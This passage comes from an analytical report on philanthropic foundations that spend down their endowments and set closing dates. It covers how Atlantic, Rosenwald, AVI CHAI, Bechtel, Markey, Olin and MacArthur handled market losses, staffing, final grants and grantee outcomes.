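Some of this reserve probably went to the Fellows as well. Under the 2016 payment schedule, Atlantic should have owed $345 million at the end of 2018, but it owed about $396 million, so it had either delayed some payments or made new promises. In his closing message in *The Atlantic Philanthropies Signs Off*, Oechsli put the total for the Fellows at more than $740 million, about $80 million above Lurie's figure. Feeney signed the papers to dissolve the foundation in 2020, as planned.

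Atlantic was less successful at predicting how much it would spend. Its lifetime grants came to just over $8 billion, including those it made before 2002, which came close to $400 million in some years. Even with running costs added, it probably spent less after 2002 than the $7.5 billion it had projected.

### The Rosenwald Fund and its Sears shares

The Rosenwald Fund began its spend-down with almost no protection against a fall in the market, and it still depended on its shares in Sears, Roebuck when the crash came in 1929. By 1932 the shares had lost more than 90% of their value. The fund had made promises based on the earlier price, and the Depression nearly ruined it. It kept its work going with money from other foundations.

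The fund needed bonds or cash to cover the grants it had already promised. Buying shares in other companies would not have helped much, because the American market fell by more than 80%. A foundation that owns shares in a single company can also lose most of its money in a good market if that company fails. It may struggle to sell a large holding without pushing down the price, and the donor may not want it to sell. Some AI safety donors run a similar risk because their wealth is in shares of AI companies.

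A single holding can also do very well. Feeney's gift to Atlantic, estimated at between $500 million and $1 billion, was mostly shares in Duty Free Shoppers, the retailer he had co-founded. When Atlantic sold the shares about twelve years later, its endowment, including other investments, was worth at least $3.5 billion. Atlantic could risk holding the shares because it had promised little relative to its wealth and had no closing date in those years, and it sold them before it adopted a schedule.

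Sources disagree about how much the Rosenwald Fund spent. Some say $22.5 million and others $70 million. The lower figure fits the fund's own spending. The fund had $20 million in 1928, which would have paid for about $32 million of grants over 20 years with a steady real return of 5% and no crash. Inflation would raise that total somewhat, but not to anywhere near $70 million. The higher figure must include other money, probably Rosenwald's personal gifts and perhaps what local people and governments contributed to the schools.

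The losses left less to spend, which may be one reason the fund closed nine years before its limit, but the trustees were free to finish early in any case.

### Three other responses to the 2008 crisis

A foundation that loses money during a spend-down can cut its grants, close sooner or find more money. A foundation with $1 billion, a real return of 5% and 20 years left can spend $80 million a year. After a 25% loss, it can keep its closing date by cutting its grants to $60 million a year. If it keeps spending $80 million, its money will run out after 13 years, seven years early.

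The AVI CHAI Foundation brought its closing date forward by seven years, from 2026 to 2019. This shortened its relationship with grantees, but it meant the foundation didn't have to spread its smaller endowment over the original period. The foundation didn't decide to close until 2005, but that still left more than ten years to prepare grantees.

Later it may have had the opposite problem of too much money. With $457 million left in 2015 and four years to go, it would have had to spend more than $110 million a year to finish on time, though it may already have promised some of that money. Some of the leaders whom Loh and Buteau interviewed found it hard to spend as fast as they had planned. Good returns make a foundation more likely to fall behind its spending schedule. Coates called having too much money a "high-quality problem", which is fair if the foundation has several years left to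 find good uses for it.

The Andrea and Charles Bronfman Philanthropies in New York decided in 2001 to close in 2016, and it met that date because its donor topped up its funds. This is the most comfortable solution, but it requires a donor who is alive, willing and still rich after the crash that hit the foundation. Rosenwald died in January 1932, while the Depression was still getting worse, so his trustees could not ask him for more.

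ClearWay Minnesota, an anti-smoking charity set up in 1998 to last 25 years, responded by moving into safer assets. Safer assets protect a foundation against another fall but make it harder to recover from the last one. An endowment that had fallen from $100 million to $70 million would grow, after ten years without spending, to about $85 million at a real return of 2%, and to about $125 million at 6%. Atlantic had sold its shares before the crash, so it avoided much of this cost. Still, a foundation with only a few years left may be right to accept the loss, because another one could leave it unable to keep its promises.

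### How firmly the dates have held

Atlantic and Bronfman closed when they planned to. Rosenwald closed nine years early, Olin two and AVI CHAI seven, although the original dates for Rosenwald and Olin were only outer limits. None of the five asked for more time. Setting a closing date seems to be quite an effective way to make a foundation stop, but a much less effective way to guarantee how long its grants will last.

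This record probably makes closing dates look firmer than they are, because a foundation that quietly drops its date and becomes perpetual disappears from lists of limited-life foundations. Edward Filene's fund had no fixed closing date, and his trustees kept it going although he hadn't wanted it to be perpetual.

Atlantic met its closing date because it could adjust almost everything else. Its trustees cut the annual target before the plan was properly under way, limited payments in 2009 and ended programmes early to make room for the last grants. They also had about 14 years between setting the date and making their final commitments. A foundation with three or four years left has far fewer chances to correct a mistake, so it has a much stronger reason to hold cash and safe bonds from the start. It would also give up less by doing so. On a five-year plan, a real return of 2% instead of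 5.6% reduces annual spending by only about a tenth.

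## Can a foundation spend faster without spending worse?

Atlantic met its closing date, but a foundation can spend all its money on schedule and still make poor grants. Supporters of closing dates say a date forces a foundation to focus, because its staff must decide what they can finish and drop the rest. Sceptics say it makes staff give money away before they have found good uses for it. A foundation could also feel too little urgency while the date is far off and then run short of time as it approaches.

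Faster spending usually lowers the average quality of grants, even if staff don't rush their decisions. Suppose a foundation can choose among ten reading programmes that cost $1 million each. The best would teach 2,000 children to read, the next 1,800, and so on down to 200. With $5 million, the foundation funds the best five and teaches 8,000 children. With $10 million, it funds all ten and teaches 11,000. The average falls from 1,600 children per million dollars to 1,100, but the extra $5 million still pays for teaching 3,000 children. Whether that is a good use of the money depends on what the foundation could have done with it later.

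Haste is a separate problem. Staff who have no time to compare the ten programmes may fund the wrong five, and a good programme may fail because nobody helped it through its first year.

A foundation can also look for new projects, or persuade good organisations to take on bigger ones. Bridgespan's *Atlantic Philanthropies Big Bets* counts more than 60% of Atlantic's giving as very large grants of this kind. It warns that few big projects are ready to start when a donor looks for them, and that donors and nonprofit leaders can take years to build the relationships such grants depend on. A closing date limits the time a foundation has for this work.

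### The 2017 study of 11 foundations

Much of the testimony that a closing date brings focus comes from Loh and Buteau. They started from Duke University's list of limited-life foundations and found 18 with staff, a leader they could email and a closing date between 2016 and 2026. Fifteen of the leaders filled in a questionnaire, and 11 gave hour-long interviews between January and May 2016. The Bechtel Foundation paid for the study, helped plan the questions and was one of the 11 foundations interviewed. All the interviewees reviewed what the study said about them before it was published.

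This was a reasonable way to collect practical advice, but it couldn't show whether a closing date had improved anyone's grants. Loh and Buteau had no perpetual foundations to compare with, didn't interview grantees and didn't rate any grants. All but one of the foundations were still years from closing, so their leaders couldn't know how the last grants would turn out. The seven leaders who didn't give interviews may also have had a harder time than the 11 who did.

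The changes the leaders made are better evidence than how they felt. AVI CHAI's North American office limited itself to two fields and stopped making one-off grants. After the 2008 crash, its trustees rated every programme on how well it fit their priorities, how many people it reached and how deeply it affected them, and they closed some programmes early. The John Merck Fund set measures and benchmarks for each of its programmes for the first time. About 14 years before it was due to close, ClearWay Minnesota adopted the goal of getting the state's smoking rate below 9%. The Bronfman foundation stopped taking on new grantees four years before it closed, because its president thought four years was too short for the kind of relationship it wanted.

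A perpetual foundation could do any of this, and the recession gave AVI CHAI another reason to cut programmes. But a board with no closing date can always put off such decisions for another year. Yossi Prager of AVI CHAI said that he and his colleagues were more honest about which grantees could survive, because they would not be there to support the ones that couldn't.

The Bechtel Foundation took longer to narrow its focus. It decided in 2009 to close and merged its four programmes into two in 2012, but its leaders still thought they were working on too many issues with too many grantees. In 2013 they set up a small team to help refine the strategy. The foundation then moved away from local services towards a few large initiatives, and made final grants to more than 100 organisations that no longer fitted the strategy. By then, at least four of the 11 years between its decision and its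 closing date had passed.

### Finding enough good uses for the money

The Fund for Democratic Communities had trouble spending its money as fast as it planned. Around 2010 it gave its investment managers a ten-year spending forecast, then missed its annual goal four years in a row. Marnie Thompson told Loh and Buteau that the fund hadn't been able to spend well at the levels it had projected. It first met its goal in 2015. By then its staff had closer relationships with their partners and had spent longer developing ideas, so they could see sooner which projects would not produce results in time.

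The fund had a staff of six and $7 million left in 2016, so it needed to spend about $1.75 million a year to finish by 2020. Spending even this modest amount was difficult because it worked with community groups in the American South. Thompson said in Nonprofit Quarterly's *More Foundations Are Opting Out of Perpetuity* that the fund wanted to spend at the rate those communities "could productively absorb".

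Missing the targets may have been the right decision, since the fund could presumably have met them by making grants it had less faith in. But the money it held back still had to be spent before 2020. If a fund plans to spend $1 million a year for ten years but spends only half that much in each of the first four, it has to spend about $1.33 million a year for the remaining six, even without any investment returns.

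The Bechtel Foundation hired more people to do the spending, growing from nine staff to 40 within a few years. It had to write new policies and set up new structures as it went. Many of the early recruits were young grantmakers who learned on the job. Four years before it was due to close, its president, Lauren Dachs, no longer felt she had time to train anyone. The foundation then struggled to find experienced people who would be enthusiastic about managing grants that somebody else had chosen.

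AVI CHAI avoided most of this because it planned to keep its spending roughly level. It hired two extra people on three-year contracts and let them go afterwards. The Brainerd Foundation kept its grants close to their old level and didn't expand its staff. How much a foundation needs to hire seems to depend on how sharply its spending rises, and a closing date doesn't always cause a sharp rise.

Hiring more grantmakers helps a foundation examine more proposals, but the organisations it funds have to grow too. Barbara Kibbe, who ran the team that refined Bechtel's strategy, warned that a lot of money in a short time could "bloat an organization" and leave it dependent on a funder that was about to close. Partnerships with other funders also took longer to build than she had expected. Some that had looked strong collapsed, too late to be replaced. She advised foundations to set some money aside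 for unforeseen opportunities, so that they wouldn't have to take money back from existing programmes.

Closing foundations also have to keep experienced staff from leaving early. AVI CHAI let employees who stayed until the last day start drawing their pensions at once, while those who left sooner had to wait until 65. When Loh and Buteau did their interviews, nobody who qualified had left. Prager called the offer "a double-edged sword" because it gave people security but removed any incentive to look for a job that might suit them better. AVI CHAI also offered to pay for degrees and training, but with three years to go, few people had accepted.

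### Ostrower's comparison with perpetual foundations

Ostrower's 2003 survey covered 850 foundations, of which 70 planned a limited life and 650 planned to be perpetual, so she could compare the two kinds. The survey asked foundations what they thought made a foundation effective, and how they handled grants, communications, evaluation and work with other funders. She hadn't designed it to study closing dates, so she followed up with interviews in 2007 and 2008. Atlantic paid for the follow-up study.

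If a closing date made foundations focus, those that had one should have worked in fewer fields. They didn't. They were also no more likely to say that focused grantmaking areas were important to being effective, and they made long-term grants about as often. Size was a better guide to how a foundation behaved than whether it planned to close. There were some differences:

| Answer in the 2003 survey | Limited-life | Perpetual |
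|---|---|---|
| Often gives general operating support, which grantees can spend as they choose | 46% | 36% |
| Often funds applications it didn't ask for | 21% | 37% |
| Says it does an excellent job of managing its assets | 24% | 37% |
| Says it is excellent at leveraging its resources for greater impact | 33% | 23% |

The gap in the last row could be due to chance, and it reflects only the foundations' opinions of themselves. The gap on unrequested applications may have more to do with living donors, since half of the limited-life foundations had a living donor, compared with about a fifth of the perpetual ones. The two groups reported similar satisfaction with their grants.

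This weakens the claim that a closing date brings focus, but doesn't refute it. The survey included only 70 limited-life foundations, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also didn't record how many years each had left, and a foundation due to close 25 years after its donor's death has no more reason to hurry than a perpetual one while the donor is still alive.

The survey is an equally weak test of the effects of spending quickly, because some of the limited-life foundations weren't doing so. One executive director told Ostrower that the board saw no need to spend down yet and usually paid out only a little over 5%.

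She interviewed 31 leaders of 29 foundations, all with at least $20 million, starting with the largest and working down. More than a third of those with a limited life said it had no influence on them. A few said it had made them more focused, and one of these had a fairly short time left. Another said that the focus comes late, because it is hard to concentrate on a distant end date. Bechtel's slow start fits this account.

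More than half of the foundations had done no planning for their closure. One started planning so late that its board felt it had too little time and had to get legal approval to extend its closing date. The better-known foundations have not asked for more time.

Ostrower also heard some direct evidence that haste does harm. One foundation admitted that the pressure to spend had led to some poor grants. Others were drawn to large, established institutions because small groups could not take very large sums. A couple of leaders thought spending down made them more innovative, but another had become more cautious, knowing there would be no second chance. These are a handful of opinions from anonymous foundations, so they show that a deadline can cause these problems but not how often.

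### How Atlantic narrowed its work

After deciding in 2002 to close, Atlantic chose four fields: ageing, children and young people, public health, and reconciliation and human rights. To concentrate on them, it negotiated an exit from two older programmes, one for higher education and one for strengthening charities and foundations. Chuck Feeney kept a separate programme for his own projects.

The closing date had clearly helped narrow Atlantic's work to four fields, but it didn't settle how Atlantic would work within them. Lurie describes how the approach changed with each chief executive, although all three had the same closing date. Under John Healy, Atlantic made large grants to fewer organisations. Gara LaMarche, who took over in 2007, thought that only governments could deal with problems on the scale that concerned Atlantic. He put more money into campaigns to change public policy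 and made smaller grants to more organisations. Christopher Oechsli went back to large grants after 2011.

Atlantic had no plan for its final grants until 2012, ten years after it decided to close and four years before its last commitments. Lurie attributes the delay mostly to changes in leadership. Oechsli's staff then reviewed every line of work to see what it could still achieve and how soon Atlantic could end it.

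Oechsli also stopped giving each programme a sum to spend. Annmarie Benedict, a former programme officer, described the new rule as "we spend to value, not to budget". Each grant had to be worth making in its own right and fit the final plan. Steve McConnell, who had run Atlantic's work in the United States, said people at most organisations hurry to use up their budgets because they would otherwise have to give the money back. The new rule removed that reason to hurry, although the foundation as a whole still had to commit everything by the end of 2016.

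### Atlantic's last grants

Atlantic gave its final grants to a small number of organisations that it thought could have a lasting influence, and above all to the Atlantic Fellows. Oechsli later said that "our runway was just a little too short". Benedict thought some of the projects were exciting but had too little time to settle before Atlantic's staff had to leave them.

One of them, in northern California, aimed to prepare school students for well-paid jobs in health care and depended on several organisations that had never worked together. Atlantic made the grants a few months before its programme officer was due to leave, so nobody had time to build relationships between the groups or get them to agree on how to run the project. Two of the grantees then changed leaders. Atlantic had also decided to pay out most of these five-year grants in the first 18 months, which probably left it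 with less influence when things went wrong. Atlantic had arranged for another foundation to monitor the project, but its own few remaining staff still had to spend a lot of time getting the project on track.

Atlantic put together another risky project almost as quickly, to raise capital for health care in poor communities. Its programme officer was also about to leave, but she recommended that the consultants who had helped her design the project stay on and work closely with the grantee. The project met all its targets, and other investors eventually put in three times as much as Atlantic. Lurie's two examples suggest that a foundation can make a large grant quickly if somebody who knows the project is there to look after it. Two projects aren't enough to prove this, and the California one was also harder because it needed several organisations to cooperate.

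The Atlantic Philanthropies (2018) asked current and former staff and board members, but no grantees, where its work had fallen short, and drew ten lessons from their answers. It admits that it went on making grants into 2011 much as it always had, and sometimes behaved like a perpetual foundation. Atlantic quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that the prospect of being hanged concentrates the mind, but says it often didn't act as though it believed it would close.

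The list also includes nearly the opposite mistake. In its final years, Atlantic wanted more certainty that its grants would succeed, so it sometimes passed up new opportunities or stuck to a plan after circumstances had changed. It may have ended some good work too hastily. By 2012, according to The Atlantic Philanthropies, it was making choices that would soon be final, whereas most foundations can reconsider theirs later. The closing date eventually focused people's attention, but it also made them reluctant to take risks or change course.

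Foundations seldom publish their mistakes, so Atlantic deserves credit for the list. But the people who made the grants may not have known about every failure, and a grantee might have named different ones.

### Keeping Atlantic's staff until the end

Atlantic had 124 staff in 2010 and about 21 by March 2018. It had to let people go as their work ended while keeping those it still needed. In 2013 it gave each employee either a fixed leaving date or a date until which their job was safe, with at least six months' notice. Managers had assumed people would be glad to have their jobs extended, but some preferred a fixed date because it let them plan.

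Severance pay rose with length of service. Employees who left up to three months before their end date still received all of it, and those who left earlier received part. These terms were more lenient than AVI CHAI's pension offer, because employees who found a good job could leave early without losing all their severance. In a confidential survey, staff generally described the terms as generous and fair.

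Managers still misjudged how many people they would need. The team that administered grants shrank too quickly, and they had to add someone. Closing the foundation also created work they hadn't expected. McConnell thought it might be better to keep people a little longer than seems necessary, so they don't have to rush the last grants.

From 2014, Atlantic also offered departing staff paid fellowships of up to a year at organisations in fields it cared about. These were separate from the Atlantic Fellows. The first staff fellowship went to a receptionist, who joined a large human rights organisation. To avoid conflicts of interest, staff couldn't go to an organisation that was hoping for an Atlantic grant.

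The Atlantic Philanthropies' *Supporting Atlantic's Staff in its Final Phase* reports 49 fellowships, which cost $6.7 million in total, or about $137,000 each. The total was less than 0.1% of the foundation's lifetime grants. The fellowships were probably worth the money if they persuaded even a few experienced people to stay and supervise the last few hundred million dollars. Oechsli acknowledged that many smaller foundations couldn't afford them, but he thought cheaper measures, such as early notice and openness about plans, also mattered.

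### The last week of the federal budget year

None of these accounts measures how good the grants were. The best quantitative evidence on spending deadlines comes from the US government, where most agencies must commit their annual budgets by 30 September or lose what is left. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2013) covers 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. Agencies committed 8.7% of the money in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for the other weeks.

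An agency can end up in this position by being careful. Suppose it has $12 million a year and normally needs $6 million in each half. It spends $5 million in the first half and keeps $7 million for the second in case of an emergency. If there is no emergency, it has a spare $1 million near the end of September, and it gains nothing by returning the money. So it buys something, even if the purchase is worth much less than that to the public.

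To see whether the late purchases were worse, Liebman and Mahoney looked at 686 large computer projects worth $130 billion. The government scored each one from 0 to 10, based on its cost, its schedule and the opinion of the agency's chief information officer. Of the money for projects that began in the last week of the year, 48.7% went to projects that scored below 4, compared with 8.6% for the rest of the year. The odds of a lower score were 2.2 to 5.6 times as high in the last week, depending on which differences between the projects they adjusted for.

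A few very large projects with low scores account for much of that gap. If every project counts equally, 10.6% of the last-week projects scored below 4, still almost twice the 5.7% of the others. The gap also comes almost entirely from the officers' opinions, since the last-week projects did about as well as the others on cost and schedule. That may be because agencies can reset their targets after missing them. The version published in the *American Economic Review* (Liebman and Mahoney 2017) also reports the fivefold surge and substantially lower ratings.

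The scores are probably lower because agencies leave their least important projects until last, because officials who have to sign many contracts at once have less time for each, or both. The contracts show some sign of time pressure. The share that agencies opened to competition but that drew only one bid was about 20% over the whole period, and 1.7 percentage points higher in the last week. Liebman and Mahoney couldn't tell which reason mattered more. To check whether the late projects simply came from less competent offices, they compared projects from the same office and found a similar drop in quality.

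The Justice Department could carry unspent money for computer projects into the next year. Its spending on those projects didn't surge in the last week of the year, and their quality didn't drop, although this is only one department with a small number of contracts. Liebman and Mahoney also estimated that if every agency could do the same, Congress could cut budgets by 13% and get the same value, and that even a three-month extension would bring almost three-quarters of the benefit.

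A foundation with a closing date is much more like the Justice Department than like a typical agency. It can carry money over every year until the last one, so it has no reason to rush each September. Even then it doesn't lose unspent money, because it can make one large gift to a university or pass the remainder to another funder. It also chose the date and usually has ten years or more to prepare for it. Making a grant is also quite different from buying a computer system, so there is no reason to expect the same drop in quality.

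Federal agencies spent at almost five times their usual rate, but Atlantic's own figures show no surge of that size. The $660 million for the Atlantic Fellows was more than three-quarters of its commitments in 2015 and 2016, so it committed less than $880 million over the two years, or under $440 million a year. That is at most about a tenth more than the $400 million a year it had originally planned to spend.

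Lack of attention to each project is the problem most likely to carry over. Federal officials had too many contracts to sign in one week, and Atlantic had too few people left to look after the grants it had just made. A foundation can avoid the rush by spreading its grants over several years, but it could still have too few people to look after them if the staff who chose the last grants leave before those projects are running.

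## What the grants achieved and whether it lasted

The Rosenwald Fund's school-building grants are probably the best-measured work of any foundation that set a closing date. Between 1913 and 1932, Julius Rosenwald and then his fund helped build nearly 5,000 schools for Black children in the rural South. Economists have since used census and army records to trace those children into adulthood.

### Matching grants for rural schools

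Booker T. Washington, principal of the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, worked out the programme with Rosenwald. White-run school boards across the South spent very little on Black pupils. As late as 1930, the average county spent 39 cents per head on salaries in Black schools for every dollar in white ones.

Rosenwald offered matching grants, which he paid only if others contributed too. His share of the cost was about 25% for the earliest schools and 10 to 15% in the final five years. In all, the schools cost $28.4 million, and the fund supplied $4.7 million, about a sixth. At a typical school, public authorities paid about half and local Black residents about a quarter. Residents often gave land, materials and labour as well.

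Each school had to join the public system, so the state paid its teachers once it opened. The fund spent mainly on buildings, desks and blackboards, because a school board could divert cash to white schools much more easily than it could divert a schoolhouse. The fund also withheld its last payment until a building met its standards.

Because the fund required matching contributions, it turned away some communities that couldn't raise their share. The requirement also meant that Black families paid twice for schools, since their taxes already supported a school system that spent most of its money on white children.

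### What the schools did for the children

*The Impact of Rosenwald Schools on Black Achievement* (Aaronson and Mazumder, 2009) linked the fund's index cards on its building projects to census returns and to US Army enlistment records from the Second World War. The census data covered more than 640,000 children aged 7 to 17, and the army records covered nearly a million men.

By the early 1930s, the schools had room for about 36% of rural Black children of school age in the South, but coverage varied a great deal between counties and from year to year. Aaronson and Mazumder used this variation to give each child an exposure score between 0 and 1. For every year in which the child was aged 7 to 13, they estimated how many of the county's rural Black children its Rosenwald schools could hold:

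Share with a place = 45 × Rosenwald teachers / rural Black children of school age

Forty-five was a typical class size at the time. A child's exposure is the average of these shares over the seven years. If a county's schools had room for half the children but opened only when a child was 10, the share is 0.5 for four of the seven years and 0 for the other three, so the child's exposure is 0.29.

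Communities that raised money for a school may have cared more about education anyway, so their children might have done better than others even without one. Aaronson and Mazumder also looked at rural white children and urban Black children, whom the schools were not meant to serve. Suppose attendance rises by 8 percentage points among rural Black children after the schools open, and by 3 points among rural white children in the same county. A good harvest that helped both groups might explain the 3 points, so the schools get credit for only the other 5. The comparison with urban Black children removes changes that affected Black families in both urban and rural areas.

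Full exposure (a score of 1) added about 1.2 years to the schooling of rural Black men and made no real difference to the other groups. Among southern men born between 1905 and 1909, white men had about 3 more years of schooling than Black men, but the gap was 1.8 years for those born in 1925. Average exposure rose from 0.01 to 0.36 over the same period. Multiplying that rise by an effect of 1.3 years, the average of several estimates, gives 0.46 years, or 38% of the narrowing of the gap.

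| Outcome | Gain from full exposure, compared with rural white people | Share of the narrowing gap that the schools explain |
|---|---|---|
| Years of schooling | 1.2 to 1.4 years | Nearly 40% |
| Literacy, ages 15 to 22 | Almost 25 percentage points | 55% |
| School attendance, ages 7 to 17 | About 11 percentage points | 27% |

The result for years of schooling is the most convincing, because estimates from the 1940 census and the army records are almost the same. The literacy result is shakier, because the schools also appear to have lowered literacy among white people, especially in towns. That makes little sense and suggests that something other than the schools affected the literacy figures.

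Several checks support the main finding. Black attendance in 1910 was no higher in counties that later received schools than in those that never did. The schools had no effect on men's height, which schooling shouldn't change. Aaronson and Mazumder also compared Alabama's border counties with their neighbours across the state line, since the programme began in Alabama mainly because Washington happened to work there. In that comparison, a Rosenwald school raised Black attendance by 5.1 percentage points relative to white attendance, a difference that could be due to chance. Among children aged 9 to 17, who had had more time to benefit, the gain was 7.6 points and probably not due to chance.

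Aaronson and Mazumder estimate that about 650,000 children were in Rosenwald schools in 1932, and that all but 90,000 of them would have gone to school anyway. Those 90,000 account for about a third of the extra years of education. The rest came from children who stayed in school longer than they would have in the old buildings, probably because the new schools were better.

### What later studies found

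A grant can help the people who receive it without permanently changing the institution that serves them. *Closing the gap?* (Carruthers and Wanamaker, 2013), a study of school budgets, found that Rosenwald's gifts raised spending on Black schools at the time but made no lasting difference to several measures of school quality. School boards diverted some of the money to white schools, or in effect matched it with more money for them, so the gap in resources showed no sign of narrowing.

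These findings are compatible with the gains in education. *Closing the gap?* points out that extra public spending improved attendance and literacy much more for Black children than for white children, who already had decent schools. Budgets and teacher numbers also don't show whether a classroom has windows and desks.

Former pupils kept benefiting from their education. Eriksson (2020) found in *Education and Incarceration in the Jim Crow South* that full exposure to the schools lowered a Black man's chance of being in prison as an adult by 1.9 percentage points. Aaronson and Mazumder found that young Black people exposed to the schools were more likely to move north, where jobs were better. At a typical level of exposure, the share who moved within a five-year period rose from 1.4% to 2.3%.

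In the South, employers still limited the jobs Black people could get with more schooling. By 1940, women who had grown up near the schools were slightly more likely to be working, but men generally had no better jobs than before. Neither group had moved into clerical, sales or skilled craft work. These limits may have encouraged political activism. *Schooling and Political Activism in the Early Civil Rights Era* (2024) finds that the schools increased activity by the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, in the 1940s and 1950s. Its branches grew fastest where discrimination at work stopped Black people from benefiting from their education.

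Larry Kramer wondered whether building the schools more slowly and supporting them for longer might have kept them open. But a woman who learned to read in one of them in 1925 could still read in 1965, even if the school had closed.

### Did the closing date matter to the schools?

The Rosenwald Fund's building programme ended within a year of its founder's death in 1932, but the fund carried on until 1948, so these studies provide no evidence about the quality of its final grants. Aaronson and Mazumder mistakenly write that the fund itself closed when the programme did.

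Most of the building also came before Rosenwald set a closing date in April 1928, 15 years into the 19-year programme. The programme didn't depend on spending capital quickly either. The $4.7 million comes to about $250,000 a year, while a perpetual foundation with the $20 million that the fund held in 1928 could have spent $1 million a year at a 5% payout.

The results do support Rosenwald's more general belief in meeting the needs of his own time, though he could have made the same grants without setting a closing date. Aaronson and Mazumder estimate that the extra education the schools produced earned a real return of 7 to 9% a year on everyone's spending on building and maintenance, compared with the 5% a foundation might hope to earn on its endowment. Money spent on schools before the 1929 crash also did more than it would have if left in the fund's Sears shares.

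### The Markey Trust's scientists

The Lucille P. Markey Charitable Trust funded medical research for 15 years. Near the end, its trustees asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, whether they had spent the money well and what other funders could learn. Their *Evaluation of the Lucille P. Markey Trust* divides the grants into support for young scientists, support for senior researchers at particular institutions, and new ways of training doctors and researchers to turn science into treatments.

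The support for young scientists was the easiest to evaluate because the many applicants the trust had turned down provided a comparison group. The trust gave more than $50 million to its Markey Scholars, who were starting their own careers. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Markey Scholars Program* (2006) compared the scholars' jobs, publications, citations and research grants with those of "top-ranked" and "competitive" candidates who had not won, and also drew on interviews.

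Of the 87 Markey Scholars working in universities and similar institutions, 60% were at one ranked in the top ten in the main fields of biology. The figure was 34% for top-ranked candidates and 26% for competitive candidates. The committee judged the programme a success.

Some of that difference must reflect good judging. The trust was trying to choose the people who would do best, so a perfect judge would produce a large gap even if the award did nothing. But the top-ranked candidates had also impressed the judges, and they did only 8 points better than the competitive ones, while the winners did 26 points better than them. The award probably helped, through either the money or the prestige. Comparing the lowest-ranked winners with the candidates who just missed out would have been a stronger test.

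A top university job is also only a rough measure of a scientist's value. If the winners took posts that other good biologists would have filled, the trust changed who did the research more than how much got done.

Supporting people early in their careers suited a trust that was about to close. By 2006, nine years after it closed, its scholars were earning university salaries and competing for grants from other funders, so none of them depended on the trust. But many perpetual foundations run the same kind of programme.

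### Atlantic's projects after 2016

The effects of Atlantic's grants are harder to judge, because it worked in several countries and in fields as different as ageing and human rights, and there is no obvious group to compare with the people it helped.

An outsider can at least check which projects still exist. Cornell's New York City campus opened on Roosevelt Island in 2017 and still teaches students. In Ireland, Atlantic shared the cost of a national programme to build up university research, and the government continued it after Atlantic's contribution ended. The Atlantic Fellows programme has also continued, hosted by institutions such as the London School of Economics. Atlantic committed the money for it before closing, so its survival doesn't yet show that anyone else would pay for it.

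Atlantic's political grants raise a different problem, which is that it's hard to tell whether they changed the outcome. Atlantic was a major backer of the coalition that campaigned for President Obama's 2010 health reform. If the law passed because of the campaign, the grant achieved an enormous amount, because the government then spent far more on health coverage than any foundation could. But a president and a majority in Congress already wanted reform, so the law might well have passed anyway. The same uncertainty applies to most successful campaigns.

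### The organisations that Olin backed

The Olin Foundation closed in 2005, and several of the institutions it backed have prospered. It supported the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, from its early years. The society is now much larger and has greatly influenced the choice of federal judges. The foundation also paid for centres that apply economics to legal questions at leading law schools, and Harvard's still bears the Olin name.

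Other conservative donors were ready to fund the Federalist Society after Olin closed. One was the Bradley Foundation, so Olin benefited from the support of a perpetual foundation even though it distrusted perpetuity. The law schools had their own endowments and fees. Olin helped start or strengthen these institutions, but it never had to be their only source of money.

These successes are also the easiest to remember. A small magazine or research group that folded in 2007 would have left few traces, and people who write about Olin seldom ask how many such grantees there were. A fair account would require listing every grantee from, say, 1995 and finding out what became of each.

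### A perpetual foundation leaves nuclear security

A perpetual foundation can also leave its grantees without support. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would stop funding work to reduce the danger of nuclear weapons, which it had supported since the 1980s. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its spending at $460 million over three decades and another $100 million between 2015 and 2020. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which describes itself as the largest philanthropic funder left in the field, had given a little over $160 million in four decades.

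The last $100 million was part of a time-limited programme. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World*, a review concluded that the programme would not meet its ambitious goals in time. MacArthur also had a new president by then, and its lead nuclear programme officer had left for another foundation. MacArthur ended the programme earlier than planned and offered a final $30 million over three years.

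*The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used data from a network of peace and security funders to work out what the field would lose. The main replacement funder was Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors and expected to give about $10 million a year.

| Period | MacArthur, per year | Other private funders, per year | Total, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 to 2020, average | $15 million | $32 million | $47 million |
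| Final grants to 2023, as forecast in 2022 | $10 million | $42 million, including Longview | $52 million |
| After 2023, as forecast in 2022 | None | $42 million, including Longview | $42 million |

On these figures, the field as a whole would lose only about a tenth of its private money, but Toma predicted with very high confidence a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. The totals don't show which organisations lose money. MacArthur had supported several groups that had few other large funders, and Longview had no obligation to fund them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lost its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year.

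The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) draws on interviews with 68 people over 20 months. Ten organisations that the field relied on shared $12.8 million of the final grants, to use flexibly while they looked for other funders. All of them tried to raise money to replace MacArthur's, and nearly half found some. Most were still worried about keeping up their work. A couple thought their organisation or the field was in crisis, and a couple were confident. A few grantees in another part of the programme noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

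This result is mixed, and the evaluation ended just as the money ran out, so it can't show how many of the ten later shrank. Grantees gave a similarly mixed account in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. They praised the foundation for guiding them through its exits from four fields and helping them find other funding, but said the nuclear field faced the most acute problems.

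In April 2025, Carnegie, Longview and two other funders announced a new joint fund of $10.2 million over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). That is $5.1 million a year, about a third of what MacArthur used to give. The amount matches the gap that Toma predicted but may not have filled it, because her forecast already counted Carnegie's and Longview's existing giving to the field. Carnegie Corporation of New York later announced $8.2 million for twenty organisations, but eight of those grants came from the joint fund's call for proposals, so the two sums partly overlap.

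Grantees of a perpetual foundation are not necessarily safer than grantees of one that plans to close. MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees two to three years' warning, while Atlantic's grantees could have known 14 years ahead when the grants would end. MacArthur's staff concluded that a funder should have a concrete plan for the end from the start and communicate it clearly. ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation’s Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015) notes that Hewlett's programme, which ran from 2008 to 2014, similarly began without an exit date, even though it was always meant to be temporary.

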